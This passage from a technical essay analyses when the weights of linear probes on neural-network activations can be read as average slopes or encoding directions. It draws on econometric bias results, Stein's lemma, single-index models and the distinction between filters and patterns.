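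Training sets for yes-or-no concepts usually combine two clusters of activations, which violates the condition even if each cluster is normal, but the resulting error can be small. Suppose two activations both average +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no, with independent normal noise of variance 1, and that half the answers are yes. The average of h₁ given h₂ is tanh(h₂), an S-shaped curve, while the linear prediction is h₂/2. The curve and the line stay close over most of the data, so Var(Δ) is only about 0.05, compared with 1.45 for V. The probe weight is 0.167 and the average slope S is 0.155, so the weight is too large by about 7%.

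The weight is also right if f itself is linear, whatever the relation among the activations, because the bias then offsets the attenuation. For c = h₁ in the table, attenuation cuts the slope from 1 to 1/3 and the bias adds back the missing 2/3. Reporting the bias term alone could therefore be misleading, since a large bias may only be making up for attenuation.

Ishimaru (2021), in *Empirical Decomposition of the IV-OLS Gap with Heterogeneous and Nonlinear Effects*, gives the net error in a single expression, which avoids this problem. In probe notation it comes to

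w_j − S = Cov(c − S·h_j, Δ) / (V + Var Δ).

The derivation starts by subtracting S·h_j from the concept. The remainder, c − S·h_j, has an average slope of zero with respect to h_j, so only its covariance with Δ can contribute to the weight. Because Δ is uncorrelated with every linear function of the other activations, the error is zero unless the average of c − S·h_j, given the other activations, is also a nonlinear function of them. The weight therefore differs from the average slope only when both nonlinearities are present and correlated with each other.

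Kunievsky concludes that when researchers choose control variables, they should scrutinize how the controls relate to the variable of interest more than how they relate to the outcome. This is hard to apply to probing, where the outcome is the concept and the controls for one activation are the other activations in the layer. Researchers plot and test how activations relate to the concept, but the lesson calls for examining how each activation depends on the others. A layer with 4,096 coordinates has 4,096 such relations, each a function of 4,095 variables.

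### How large the errors can be

Kunievsky simulated three cases with one control variable X, drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, and a regressor T equal to a function of X plus standard normal noise. For a probe, T would be the activation of interest, X would be the only other activation, and the outcome would be the concept. Each simulation used 1,000,000 draws and ran 300 times.

| Average of T given X | Average outcome given T and X | Average slope S | Shrunk slope | Misspecification bias | Coefficient on T |
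|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^X | sin(T) + X | −0.0414 | −0.0001 | 0.0051 | 0.0049 |
| e^X | T + e^X | 1 | 0.003 | 1.994 | 1.997 |
| sin(X) | sin²(X) + X² | 0 | 0 | −0.512 | −0.512 |

The case with outcome T + e^X can be checked by hand. The variance of e^X is about 1,333, and a straight line in X accounts for about 982 of it. That leaves Var(Δ) ≈ 352, while V, the noise variance, is 1. The true slope of 1 therefore shrinks to 1/353, or about 0.003. The outcome contains e^X twice, once directly and once through T, so its covariance with Δ is 2 × 352, and the bias is 704/353 ≈ 1.994. The coefficient is the sum of the shrunken slope and the bias, about 1.997, which is nearly double the true slope and almost entirely bias.

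With outcome sin(T) + X, the coefficient has the wrong sign. (The December 2025 version prints this outcome as sin²(T) + X, but the figures are for sin(T) + X, the formula in the 2024 draft.) The curvature in sin(T) is enough to create a covariance with Δ, even though the control X enters the outcome linearly. A researcher who looked only at how X relates to the outcome would miss the problem.

These two cases are extreme, since X determines T almost completely. The remaining case is more worrying because it is milder. Its linearity gap has a variance of only 0.173, against a noise variance of 1, so attenuation would remove just 15% of any slope. The slope on T is actually zero, but the covariance of the outcome with Δ is −0.600, and dividing by 1.173 gives a coefficient of −0.512. The correlation between the outcome and Δ is only about −0.2, but the coefficient is sizeable because the outcome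 varies so much, mostly through X².

### Related results in econometrics

Economists derived parts of this result in several ways, and the differences are useful for probing. Ishimaru credits Angrist and Krueger (1999) with the average-of-slopes formula for discrete regressors. That formula has no bias term because it assumes that the average of the regressor is linear in the controls.

Even with no linearity gap, S is an average that gives some inputs more weight than others. An input's weight is proportional to how much h_j varies among inputs with the same values of the other activations. Graham and Pinto (2018), in *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function*, object that this averages over the wrong mix of subpopulations. They propose fitting a separate slope within each subpopulation and weighting each slope by how common its subpopulation is.

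The two averages can differ widely. Suppose half of a probe's inputs are computer code and half are prose, and h₂ indicates which kind each input is. The activation h₁ has a variance of 9 in code and 1 in prose, and the concept's slope on h₁ is 0 in code and 1 in prose. The probe weight on h₁ is 0.1, because 90% of the variance comes from code. Graham and Pinto's average is 0.5. Many neurons respond mainly to one kind of text, so a probe weight on such a neuron would mostly reflect the concept's slope in that kind of text.

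Misspecification bias most closely resembles contamination bias, which Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, found in regressions with several treatments. Their example simplifies Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils within each school to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or an ordinary class. In one school, 5% of pupils get a small class and 45% get an aide. In a second school of equal size, 45% get each. Small classes have no effect in either school, while aides raise scores by 1 in the second school and have no effect in the first. A regression of scores on the two treatments and the school gives an estimated effect of −0.47 for small classes.

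The nonlinearity here arises because no pupil gets both treatments. A pupil with an aide has zero probability of being in a small class at any school, but for other pupils the probability depends on the school. No weighted sum of the aide and school indicators can match that pattern. The remainder u for small classes is therefore uncorrelated with the other regressors, but it does not average zero at each of their values, so it picks up the uneven effect of the aides. Network features that never activate together depend on one another in the same way, so a probe's weight on one of them could reflect another's relation to the concept.

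Contamination can be small in practice. In the real Project STAR data, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that the effects varied enough between schools to allow a sizeable bias, but the actual bias was minimal because the variation was almost unrelated to the pattern that would have produced a large bias. The same could be true of many probes, but we can't tell from the formula alone.

When the controls predict the regressor nonlinearly, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller instead write the coefficient as an average of slopes in which some slopes may count negatively, so an effect that is positive everywhere can get a negative coefficient. This form fails if c = h₂² in the example above, because every slope with respect to h₁ is zero and no average of zeros equals 2/3. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues state the missing condition for a single yes-or-no treatment: the outcome without the treatment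 must be linear in the controls. A concept that depends nonlinearly on the other activations does not meet this condition, so the formula for a probe's weight needs Kunievsky's separate bias term.

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller advise researchers to check whether squares and products of the controls improve the prediction of the regressor. The check needs no concept labels, so running it once on a layer's activations would be enough for every concept probed in that layer. It can reveal a linearity gap, but whether the gap biases a given weight depends on the concept.

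Kunievsky gives another reason to use S as the benchmark, besides the uniqueness of its slope-averaging weights when Δ is zero. If the unexplained part of the outcome has the same variance σ² at every input, the theoretical lower limit on sampling variance is at least as low for S as for any well-behaved average of slopes that weights inputs differently. With n observations, the limit for S is σ²/(nV).

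For a yes-or-no concept, the assumption of constant variance usually fails, because labels vary most where f is near 1/2. The formula is still a useful guide to how hard it is to estimate the average slope. With σ² = 0.1 and V = 0.001, even 10,000 inputs leave a standard error of 0.1, because h_j varies so little separately from the other activations.

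## The whole weight vector as an average gradient

Reading w as a direction is less demanding than reading a single weight, because only the ratios between the weights have to be right. For some distributions of activations, these ratios are right even when f is strongly curved. The results behind this come from statistics and optimisation theory, and applying them to f and a probe is, as before, mostly a derivation.

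### Stein's lemma for a vector

Suppose h has a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then the least-squares weight vector equals the average gradient of f over the probe population:

w = E[∇f(h)].

The proof is short. The normal density p satisfies ∇p(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ)p(h). Least squares returns Σ⁻¹Cov(h, f(h)), which is

∫ f(h) Σ⁻¹(h − μ) p(h) dh = −∫ f(h) ∇p(h) dh = ∫ ∇f(h) p(h) dh,

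where the last step is integration by parts and requires that f not grow too fast. This is the vector form of Stein's lemma. It gives every weight the plain average slope at once, since joint normality leaves no linearity gaps. If f jumps across a boundary, w averages the directions perpendicular to that boundary, in proportion to the density of inputs along it.

*High-dimensional Varying Index Coefficient Models via Stein's Identity* (2018) uses a more general identity, in which the average of f(h) times −∇log p(h) equals E[∇f(h)] for any smooth density p that vanishes at infinity. The least-squares weights are the average of f(h) times Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which equals −∇log p(h) when h is normally distributed. For other distributions, −∇log p(h) is a nonlinear function of h, so least squares uses the wrong multiplier and its weights need not equal the average gradient.

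An average gradient can differ greatly from the gradient at any particular input. *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) also stresses this distinction. For example, the concept c = h₁h₂ has gradient (h₂, h₁), so the probe's weights are the two means in reverse order, (μ₂, μ₁). If h₁ averages 0 and h₂ averages 5, the probe's weight is 5 on h₁ and 0 on h₂, even though swapping the two activations leaves c unchanged.

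### Elliptical distributions

Other elliptical distributions can have heavier or lighter tails than the normal. They leave no linearity gaps either, but the average changes. *Explicit expressions for joint moments of n-dimensional elliptical distributions* (2020) quotes a version of Stein's lemma in which Cov(h, f(h)) equals Σ times the average gradient under a second, related elliptical distribution. We can write the same thing as an average over the original inputs,

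w = E[τ(h) ∇f(h)],

where τ(h) is never negative, averages one, and depends only on how far h lies from the centre. *Stein operators, kernels and discrepancies for multivariate continuous distributions* (2018) derives multipliers of this kind.

For the multivariate Student distribution, a heavy-tailed relative of the normal, with ν degrees of freedom and d activations, the multiplier works out as

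τ = (ν − 2 + D²)/(ν + d − 2),

where D² is the squared distance from the centre, scaled so that it averages d. With ν = 5 and d = 4,096 this is (3 + D²)/4,099, so an input twice as far out as another counts almost four times as much. The probe then mostly describes the slopes at unusual inputs. But τ multiplies the whole gradient of an input by one number, so it cannot favour one activation over another.

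### Concepts that depend on one direction

Suppose c depends on h only through a single weighted sum v·h, so that f(h) = g(v·h) for some curve g. Statisticians call this a single-index model. The gradient is g′(v·h)v, which points along v at every input, and its average is

w = E[g′(v·h)] v.

The probe recovers v up to scale, whatever the shape of g. David Brillinger proved this for normal inputs in 1982. For elliptical activations the formula is the same except for the factor τ inside the average.

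Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the result to any fit that minimises a convex loss, provided that the loss has a proper minimum and that the average of every weighted sum u·h, given v·h, is linear in v·h. Elliptical distributions meet the second condition for every v. Once v·h is known, c is independent of the rest of h. By Jensen's inequality, replacing u·h with its average given v·h therefore cannot raise the expected loss, whatever the candidate weight vector u. That average is a constant plus a multiple of v·h, so some multiple of v does at least as well as u, and the best vector must lie along v. The argument covers least squares, logistic regression and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

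This is the strongest defence of reading probe weights when the encoding is nonlinear. The researcher doesn't need to know g, which may saturate, switch on at a threshold or change slope repeatedly. If the concept switches on when v·h crosses a threshold, moving that threshold into the tail shrinks the weights, as it did with one activation, but all by the same factor. The ratio w₁/w₂ stays equal to v₁/v₂, so the researcher can rank the activations by weight as long as they share the same units.

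The probe's weights don't recover v if the average slope along v is zero, as for c = (v·h)² with v·h symmetric around zero. *Functional linear and single-index models* (2022) extends the method to inputs that are whole curves, with the same exception. If the average slope is close to zero, sampling noise can outweigh the small multiple of v that remains in the weights.

The other assumption is that one direction is enough. If c depends on two weighted sums, v₁·h and v₂·h, then on normal activations w is a combination of v₁ and v₂, with coefficients equal to the average slopes along each. The probe returns one vector from the plane that the two directions span, and the plane itself is lost in the averaging. (Averaging the outer products of the gradients would preserve it.)

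### How wrong the direction can be

The Li and Duan condition can hold even when the distribution of h is neither normal nor elliptical. Suppose the "yes" and "no" inputs form two normal clusters with different means and the same covariance matrix, so that the pooled distribution is neither. Then f is an S-shaped function of v·h, where v is the inverse of the within-cluster covariance matrix times the difference between the means. For this particular v, the average of h given v·h is exactly linear in v·h, so the probe's weights point in the right direction. In the earlier example with clusters at +1 and −1, both weights were too large by the same 7%, so their ratio was right.

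When the average of h given v·h is curved, Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, limit the damage. Among all weighted sums of activations that are uncorrelated with v·h, find the one whose variance v·h explains best, through a curve, and call the explained share q. Let R² be the share of the variance of c that the probe accounts for, and let θ be the angle between w and v, defined so that cos²θ is the squared correlation between w·h and v·h. Then

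sin²θ ≤ q(1 − R²) / [R²(1 − q)],

unless the right-hand side exceeds 1, in which case the bound is empty.

Duan and Li give an example with two activations distributed uniformly over a square, with v = (1, 1/3) and therefore q = 2/27. The largest possible angle is 58° if R² is 0.1, 16° if it is 0.5 and 5° if it is 0.9. If g is monotonic, the angle is at most 12.5° at any R². For a single-index concept, predictive power therefore limits the error in the weight vector's direction, although it is a poor guide to whether a weight equals a slope.

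The noisy-copy example from the previous section reaches this bound. In that example, c = h₂² and h₁ is h₂² plus noise, so v is (0, 1) and both q and R² are 2/3. For these values, the largest angle the bound allows is a right angle, and the fitted vector, (2/3, 0), is at a right angle to v.

Duan and Li also compare the worst bias with ordinary sampling error and find that the two are about equal when the number of examples is (d − 1)(1 − q)/q. For a probe on 4,096 activations with q still at 2/27, that is about 51,000 examples. Many probes train on far fewer, so their sampling error would be larger than the worst bias. But q is a maximum over all weighted sums, so it could easily be larger in a layer with thousands of activations, which would lower the number of examples at which the two are equal.

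### Logistic probes

A fitted logistic probe satisfies two conditions: its errors, c − σ(w·h + b), average zero and are uncorrelated with every activation. Hence

Cov(h, f(h)) = Cov(h, σ(w·h + b)).

If h is normal, Stein's lemma applies to both sides. The left side is Σ·E[∇f(h)], and the right side is Σw·E[σ′(w·h + b)]. Cancelling Σ gives

w = E[∇f(h)] / E[σ′(w·h + b)].

When the inputs are normally distributed, the logistic weight vector is a scalar multiple of the least-squares vector. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016) prove this in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems* and trace the result to Fisher in the 1930s. It holds however the labels relate to the inputs, even when the logistic model is wrong.

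The slope σ′ never exceeds 1/4, so the logistic weights are at least four times as large as the least-squares weights. For f(h) = σ(2h₁) with standard normal activations, the logistic weight on h₁ is 2 and E[σ′] is about 0.151, so the least-squares weight is about 0.30.

The formula has w on both sides, so it has to be solved for w. The only other unknown is b, which the share of "yes" answers determines. When activations are normally distributed, a logistic probe therefore contains no information about f beyond the least-squares weights and that share. If the logistic and least-squares probes point in clearly different directions on a large sample, the activations cannot be normally distributed.

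Erdogdu and colleagues also allow some departure from normality. They assume that a linear transformation makes the p inputs independent, with tails no heavier than a normal's, and that the weights are spread over many inputs. Under these and some further technical conditions, the least-squares vector and the suitably rescaled logistic vector differ in each coordinate by at most a constant divided by p. Each weight is of order 1/√p, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√p. If only a few weights are non-zero, their number replaces p in the bound, so the result guarantees little for a probe on five features.

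### Ridge probes

A ridge probe adds the penalty λ|w|² to the average squared error. Its weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹Cov(h, f(h)), where I is the identity matrix, and on normal activations that equals

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σ E[∇f(h)].

Along a principal direction of the activations with variance s, the penalty multiplies the average gradient by s/(s + λ), so it barely changes the high-variance components and shrinks the low-variance ones. For example, if two uncorrelated activations have variances 100 and 1, the average gradient is (1, 1), and λ = 10, the ridge weights are 0.91 and 0.09. Even for a single-index concept, the weights may no longer point along v, because the penalty tilts them towards high-variance directions unless v is itself a principal direction.

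With a ridge penalty, the units of each activation matter, which they do not for unpenalised least squares. *Less is MoE* (2026) reports the average magnitude of each intermediate activation in Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model from Alibaba. The median is 0.17 and the 99th percentile is 1.17. Without standardisation, the penalty would shrink the weights on typical activations much more than those on the largest.

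As λ grows, Σ becomes negligible beside λI, and w approaches Cov(h, c)/λ. For a yes-or-no concept that is true for a fraction π of examples, Cov(h, c) is π(1 − π) times the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. If the activations are normally distributed, w is the average gradient at λ = 0. As λ grows, the direction of w approaches the difference of class means, whatever the distribution of the activations.

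A penalised logistic probe follows a similar path. With a penalty of (λ/2)|w|² and a = E[σ′(w·h + b)], its weights on normal activations are

w = (aΣ + λI)⁻¹ Σ E[∇f(h)],

which is the ridge formula of Erdogdu and colleagues in different notation. Researchers often apply such a penalty without choosing it, since the logistic regression in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, includes one by default. Two studies that both report "the probe direction" may then be reporting different points on this path. As the moral-concept study showed, the choice can matter in practice.

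### More activations than examples

These formulas describe a probe fitted to the whole population. Real probes often have more activation dimensions than training examples. Barring exact coincidences in the data, some hyperplane then separates the classes perfectly, whatever the labels are. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) states that finite logistic weights exist if and only if no hyperplane separates the two classes, so they don't exist in this case. *Probing the Probes* reports perfect separation for all 148 image concepts it tested.

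Having more examples than activations does not guarantee that a probe has finite maximum-likelihood weights. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, prove that for normally distributed activations, finite weights almost never exist once the ratio of activations to examples exceeds a sharp threshold. The threshold depends on how strongly the activations predict the label. It is 1/2 when the labels are pure noise, so a probe on 4,096 activations needs more than 8,192 examples, and more still when the activations do predict the label. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the transition is also sharp at finite sample sizes.

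When the data are separable, as they are for the moral-concept probes, the training procedure determines the direction of the weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that some directions that separate the training examples fail on new data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the separating hyperplane farthest from its nearest example.

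The margin approaches its maximum extremely slowly. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) gives the rate as 1/log t after t steps, so halving the remaining gap requires squaring the number of steps. With classes of equal size and all weights starting at zero, the first step of gradient descent moves w along the difference of class means.

Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, can approach a different direction. Its update divides by a running measure of gradient size plus a small stability constant. With a fixed positive constant, Adam also approaches the maximum-margin direction. Without the constant, it maximises the margin relative to the largest single weight instead of the length of w. The constant matters only once the gradients have shrunk to about its size, usually 10⁻⁸, and training may stop long before that. *Implicit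 Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that processing one example at a time can also change the direction Adam approaches, in a way that depends on the dataset.

An example with four data points shows how much this matters. The "yes" examples are (2, 1) and (6, 1), and the "no" examples are (−2, −1) and (−6, −1).

| Fit | Direction of w | Weight on h₁ relative to h₂ |
|---|---|---|
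| Gradient descent, after one step | (4, 1) | 4 |
| Gradient descent, in the limit | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Adam on all examples at once, no stability constant, in the limit | (1, 1) | 1 |

All three vectors classify every example correctly, but none estimates the average gradient, because the four points contain no information about how f behaves between the classes.

Gradient descent from zero also confines w to the span of the training activation vectors, because every step adds a combination of those vectors. The moral-concept probes were trained on 64 examples with 2,048 activations each. If the activations varied equally in all directions, that span would contain on average 1/32 of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the cosine between the fitted weights and the true average gradient could hardly exceed 0.18. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the cosine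 could be higher, but the population formula does not guarantee this.

Even with enough examples for the weights to be finite, the fit can be noisy. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies normal inputs and a correct logistic model in which only s of the d inputs matter. It proves that any method that treats all directions alike, including gradient descent on the logistic loss, has an excess loss of at least order (d − 1)/n with n examples. A method biased towards sparse solutions achieves order s·log(d)/n. If a concept depends on five neurons out of thousands, an ordinary probe would therefore spread sampling noise over many irrelevant weights.

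### How far real activations are from normal

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, found clear departures from normality in LLaMA-3-8B's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Singh reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed a normality test at the 5% level, although the paper lists six that passed, which would leave 26. The distribution at layer 23 had two peaks. A failed test shows that a deviation is detectable, but the deviation may be small.

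The largest departures come from a few outlier coordinates. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with maximum values of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. Changing the architecture does not easily remove such outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, but training recreated the outlier inside that channel, again in a fixed coordinate and at the start token.

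These values break the normality assumption of Stein's lemma because they are rare and extreme. High variance alone would not break it, since a normal distribution can have any covariance matrix. Suppose a concept is "yes" when the sum of two independent standard normal activations, h₁ + h₂, is positive, so v has equal components. If one input in a thousand instead has the activations (50, 0), these outliers more than triple the variance of h₁ but barely change its covariance with the concept. The least-squares weights become 0.09 and 0.28, which point 28° away from v. Probes that read only the last token of a sentence avoid outliers at the start token, but probes trained on every token include them unless the researcher drops that position. The approximate result of Erdogdu and colleagues does not help here either, because its error bound grows with the cube of a measure of how heavy the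 tails are.

Clusters do less harm if they correspond to the concept itself, as the two-cluster case above showed. Clusters with another cause, such as the language of the text, can change the weight vector's direction. Suppose the concept is the same, but half the inputs are in English and half in French, and h₁ is normally distributed with variance 1 around a mean of +3 in English and −3 in French. The concept still depends equally on h₁ and h₂, but the probe's weights are 0.148 and 0.030, a ratio of about five to one. Because the activations are normal within each language, adding a language indicator to the probe restores the right direction, with a weight of 0.030 on both activations. To do this, the researcher has to know that the clusters exist and which cluster each input belongs to.

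## Why the weight vector differs from the direction that carries the concept

Most of the errors described so far came from nonlinearity. But a weight vector can point away from the encoding direction even when every relation is linear and the data are unlimited. Let c be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let e be noise with mean zero that is independent of c, and let

h₁ = c + e and h₂ = e.

Suppose a concept c equals h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are two activations, and changing c changes only h₁. A least-squares probe then predicts c perfectly with weights (1, −1). The encoding direction, along which activations move on average when the concept changes, is (1, 0), which is 45° from the weight vector.

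Both weights are correct as slopes, because f is linear and its gradient equals the weights at every input. The −1 on h₂ means that, of two inputs with the same h₁, the one with the higher h₂ has the lower c. But h₂ is independent of c, so on its own it carries no information about the concept. It gets a weight because it measures the noise in h₁, and subtracting it removes that noise.

### Filters and patterns

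Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that records a brain signal and the heartbeat, and a second that records only the heartbeat. Both sensors receive weight, so a researcher who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly place it at both. Haufe et al. call the weight vector a filter because it extracts the signal from the recordings. They call the encoding direction a pattern because it gives the strength of the signal in each recording.

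The pattern comes from a regression in the opposite direction, with the concept as the predictor and each activation in turn as the outcome:

a = Cov(h, c) / Var(c).

In the example, the two covariances are 1 and 0 and the variance of c is 1, so a = (1, 0). For a concept with values 0 and 1, the formula reduces to the mean activation of the "yes" inputs minus the mean activation of the "no" inputs. The class-mean vectors in the moral-concept study were therefore patterns. The gap between them and the probe weights does not require nonlinearity, since the cosine in the example, 0.71, is about the same as in the study.

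Least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹Cov(h, c), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so Σw/Var(c) recovers the pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove a version for any linear probe, Σw/Var(w·h), which replaces the label's variance with the variance of the probe's output. For a least-squares probe, the two formulas give vectors that differ only in length. Brain researchers still use this conversion. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies it to classifier weights before interpreting them as connections between brain regions.

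The filter and the pattern point the same way only if multiplying w by Σ leaves its direction unchanged, which means w must be a principal direction of the activations. If the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, every vector is a principal direction.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two-dimensional example to show how little the weights depend on the encoding direction. The weight vector w cancels the noise only if it is perpendicular to the noise direction, here (1, 1). If the concept moved the activations along (2, 1) instead of (1, 0), the weights would still be (1, −1). But if the noise moved them along (1, 2), the weights would become (1, −1/2). One therefore cannot infer the encoding direction from the weights alone.

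If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights have no structured noise to cancel, so they point along the encoding direction. To test whether this case is realistic, Kindermans and colleagues treated each neuron's incoming weights in VGG16, an image classifier, as a filter. They found that directions estimated from the data captured more of the relevant information in the neurons' inputs than the weights did, and concluded that structured noise is mostly what matters in practice.

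A weight on an uninformative activation can also be positive, and larger than the weight on the informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on h₁ and equal means on h₂, with correlated noise. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), and including h₂ raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Part of the two-to-one ratio reflects scale, because the standard deviation of h₁ is almost five times that of h₂. After standardisation, the weight on h₂ is about 0.43 times the weight on h₁, still far from its value of zero in the pattern.

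To measure the effect with more channels, they simulated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 recordings from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a structured distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The weights of an unpenalised probe had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.65 with an L1 penalty, which favours zero weights, and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The ridge result is consistent with ridge weights tending towards the difference of class means. The estimated patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

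In the corner of the simulated grid with a distractor but no signal, the probes consistently had large weights across repetitions. A significance test would have confirmed that these weights were not zero, but it would not have revealed that the signal was absent. Refitting on resampled data, the check that Reblitz-Richardson used, could not have revealed this either.

### Tests with a known encoding direction

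*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the distinction to concept activation vectors, directions that researchers use to represent concepts inside image classifiers. These vectors are usually the weights of a linear classifier. The paper compares such weights with patterns, first on simulated activations with two coordinates, where the concept changes only h₁.

One simulation stretches h₁ by a factor of 1,000. The pattern stretches with it, but the weight of an unpenalised logistic probe on h₁ shrinks by the same factor, because the product w₁h₁ has to stay the same. This would not change the direction of w in an infinite sample, where the weight on h₂ is zero, but in a finite sample that weight is only close to zero. Weights of (5, 0.1), for example, would become (0.005, 0.1), which is 87° from the encoding direction. Standardising the activations prevents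 this, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers commonly skip that step.

Another simulation adds noise along the direction (sin τ, −cos τ) to independent noise of variance σ² in each coordinate. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to

(1, sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, the weight vector is (1, 0.83), about 40° from the encoding direction, while the pattern stays at (1, 0). The paper's appendix gives the noise covariance the opposite sign, which flips the sign of the second weight but does not affect the argument. Standardisation does not help, because the problem is the correlation between the two coordinates.

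The image tests used three datasets in which pictures could be compared with and without a concept: skin lesions with a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma images, hand X-rays with 20% of the images in one age group brightened, and generated cartoon birds whose species depends on a single part, such as the wings or beak. For each picture, the true direction was the activation vector with the concept minus the one without it. Patterns had a higher average cosine with these true directions than support vector machine weights did, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

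This comparison favours patterns by design, because the average of many such paired differences is a difference of means. The tests on applications, such as TCAV, are fairer. TCAV takes the dot product of the concept direction and the gradient of a network's output at an input. Its score is the share of inputs for which this product is positive, so 0.5 indicates no consistent influence. For the birds, the defining part is the only valid clue to the species, so the score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, scores from patterns were as far from 0.5 as possible, while scores from classifier weights were closer to it. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance.

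Pahde and colleagues also retrained the networks to ignore the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along its estimated direction. In VGG16, the timestamp initially accounted for 62% of the relevance that an attribution method assigned to the image. Retraining with the pattern cut this to 26%, while the best of four kinds of classifier weights cut it only to 54%. The improvements in the other two networks were small, from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%. Retraining also lowered ResNet18's accuracy on unstamped images from 84% to 76%, although it raised accuracy on stamped images from 54% to 73%.

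They recommend classifier weights for tasks that only require detecting a concept, such as feeding concept scores into another classifier.

### Features that accompany the concept

Patterns exclude pure noise, but they include every feature that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose h₁ is 1 in images with a horse and 0 in others, and h₂ is 1 in images with grass and 0 in others. If 90% of horse images contain grass and only 10% of other images do, the pattern for "horse" is (1, 0.8). The least-squares weights are (1, 0), so here only the weights isolate the horse. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that patterns also pick up correlated processes, but they consider this less serious because a channel in the pattern at least depends statistically on the target, while a channel with a large weight may not.

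Weights can also reflect features that accompany the concept, especially if no single activation identifies the concept cleanly. *Probing the Probes* (2025) tests how well a probe can perform by relying on such features. For each of 148 kinds of object, the researchers fitted a standard logistic probe to activations from a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then ran this probe on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives. A second probe learned to separate those false positives from ordinary images without the object.

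No image in the second probe's training set contained the object, but the probe still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe and 50% for guessing. The mean cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62, while the most similar pair of different objects, countertop and toilet, had a cosine of 0.54.

A direction fitted entirely to differences among images without the object can still detect the object fairly well (74%), so accuracy is a poor guide to what the weights represent here too. The researchers also interpret the high cosine similarity as a sign that much of the standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, but the experiment cannot establish this because the standard probe's own scores determined which images counted as false positives.

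Inputs selected for a high value of w·h differ from other inputs mainly along the pattern of w, and a new probe fitted to that difference tends to recover w. If the activations were normally distributed and the data unlimited, a second least-squares probe would point in exactly the same direction as the first, regardless of how well the first represented the concept. Some of the 74% may also arise this way, since the standard probe was fitted to images with the object.

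The false positives are more direct evidence of reliance on accompanying features. Those for "car" often showed roads and buildings, and those for "building" suggested that sky was important. The researchers also tested images whose backgrounds had been replaced with random ones. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for the standard probes and from 80% to 54% for patterns. Some of the drop could come from the artificial look of the edited images, but patterns did not protect against misleading backgrounds. Patterns also did not become more accurate with more training data, whereas classifier weights did.

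### Why weights and activations are different kinds of object

Weights and activations respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose we describe a layer by h′ = Ah instead of h, where A is an invertible matrix. The new list contains the same information. To make the same predictions, the new weights must satisfy w′·Ah = w·h for every h, which requires Aᵀw′ = w, or

w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

An encoding direction a is a difference between activation vectors, so applying a linear map A to the activations changes a to Aa. Unpenalised least-squares and logistic fits follow the rule for weights, but ridge fits generally do not.

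Take a probe with weights (1, 2) on (h₁, h₂), and replace the second coordinate with h₁ + h₂. Since

h₁ + 2h₂ = −h₁ + 2(h₁ + h₂),

the weights become (−1, 2). The predictions are identical for every input, but the weight on h₁ has changed sign. Both signs are correct. The first describes raising h₁ with h₂ fixed, while the second describes raising h₁ with the sum fixed, which means lowering h₂ by the same amount.

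Changing coordinates can also change the cosine between two weight vectors. A second probe with weights (1, 0) keeps those weights in the new coordinates, but its cosine with the first probe changes from 0.45 to −0.45. The moral-concept study's mean cosine of 0.26 therefore depends on the layer's coordinates as well as on the concepts. The correlation between two probes' outputs would stay the same, although it would depend on which inputs the researcher used.

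If A is a rotation, its inverse transpose is A itself, so weights and activations change in the same way and all cosines stay the same. This makes the distinction easy to overlook.

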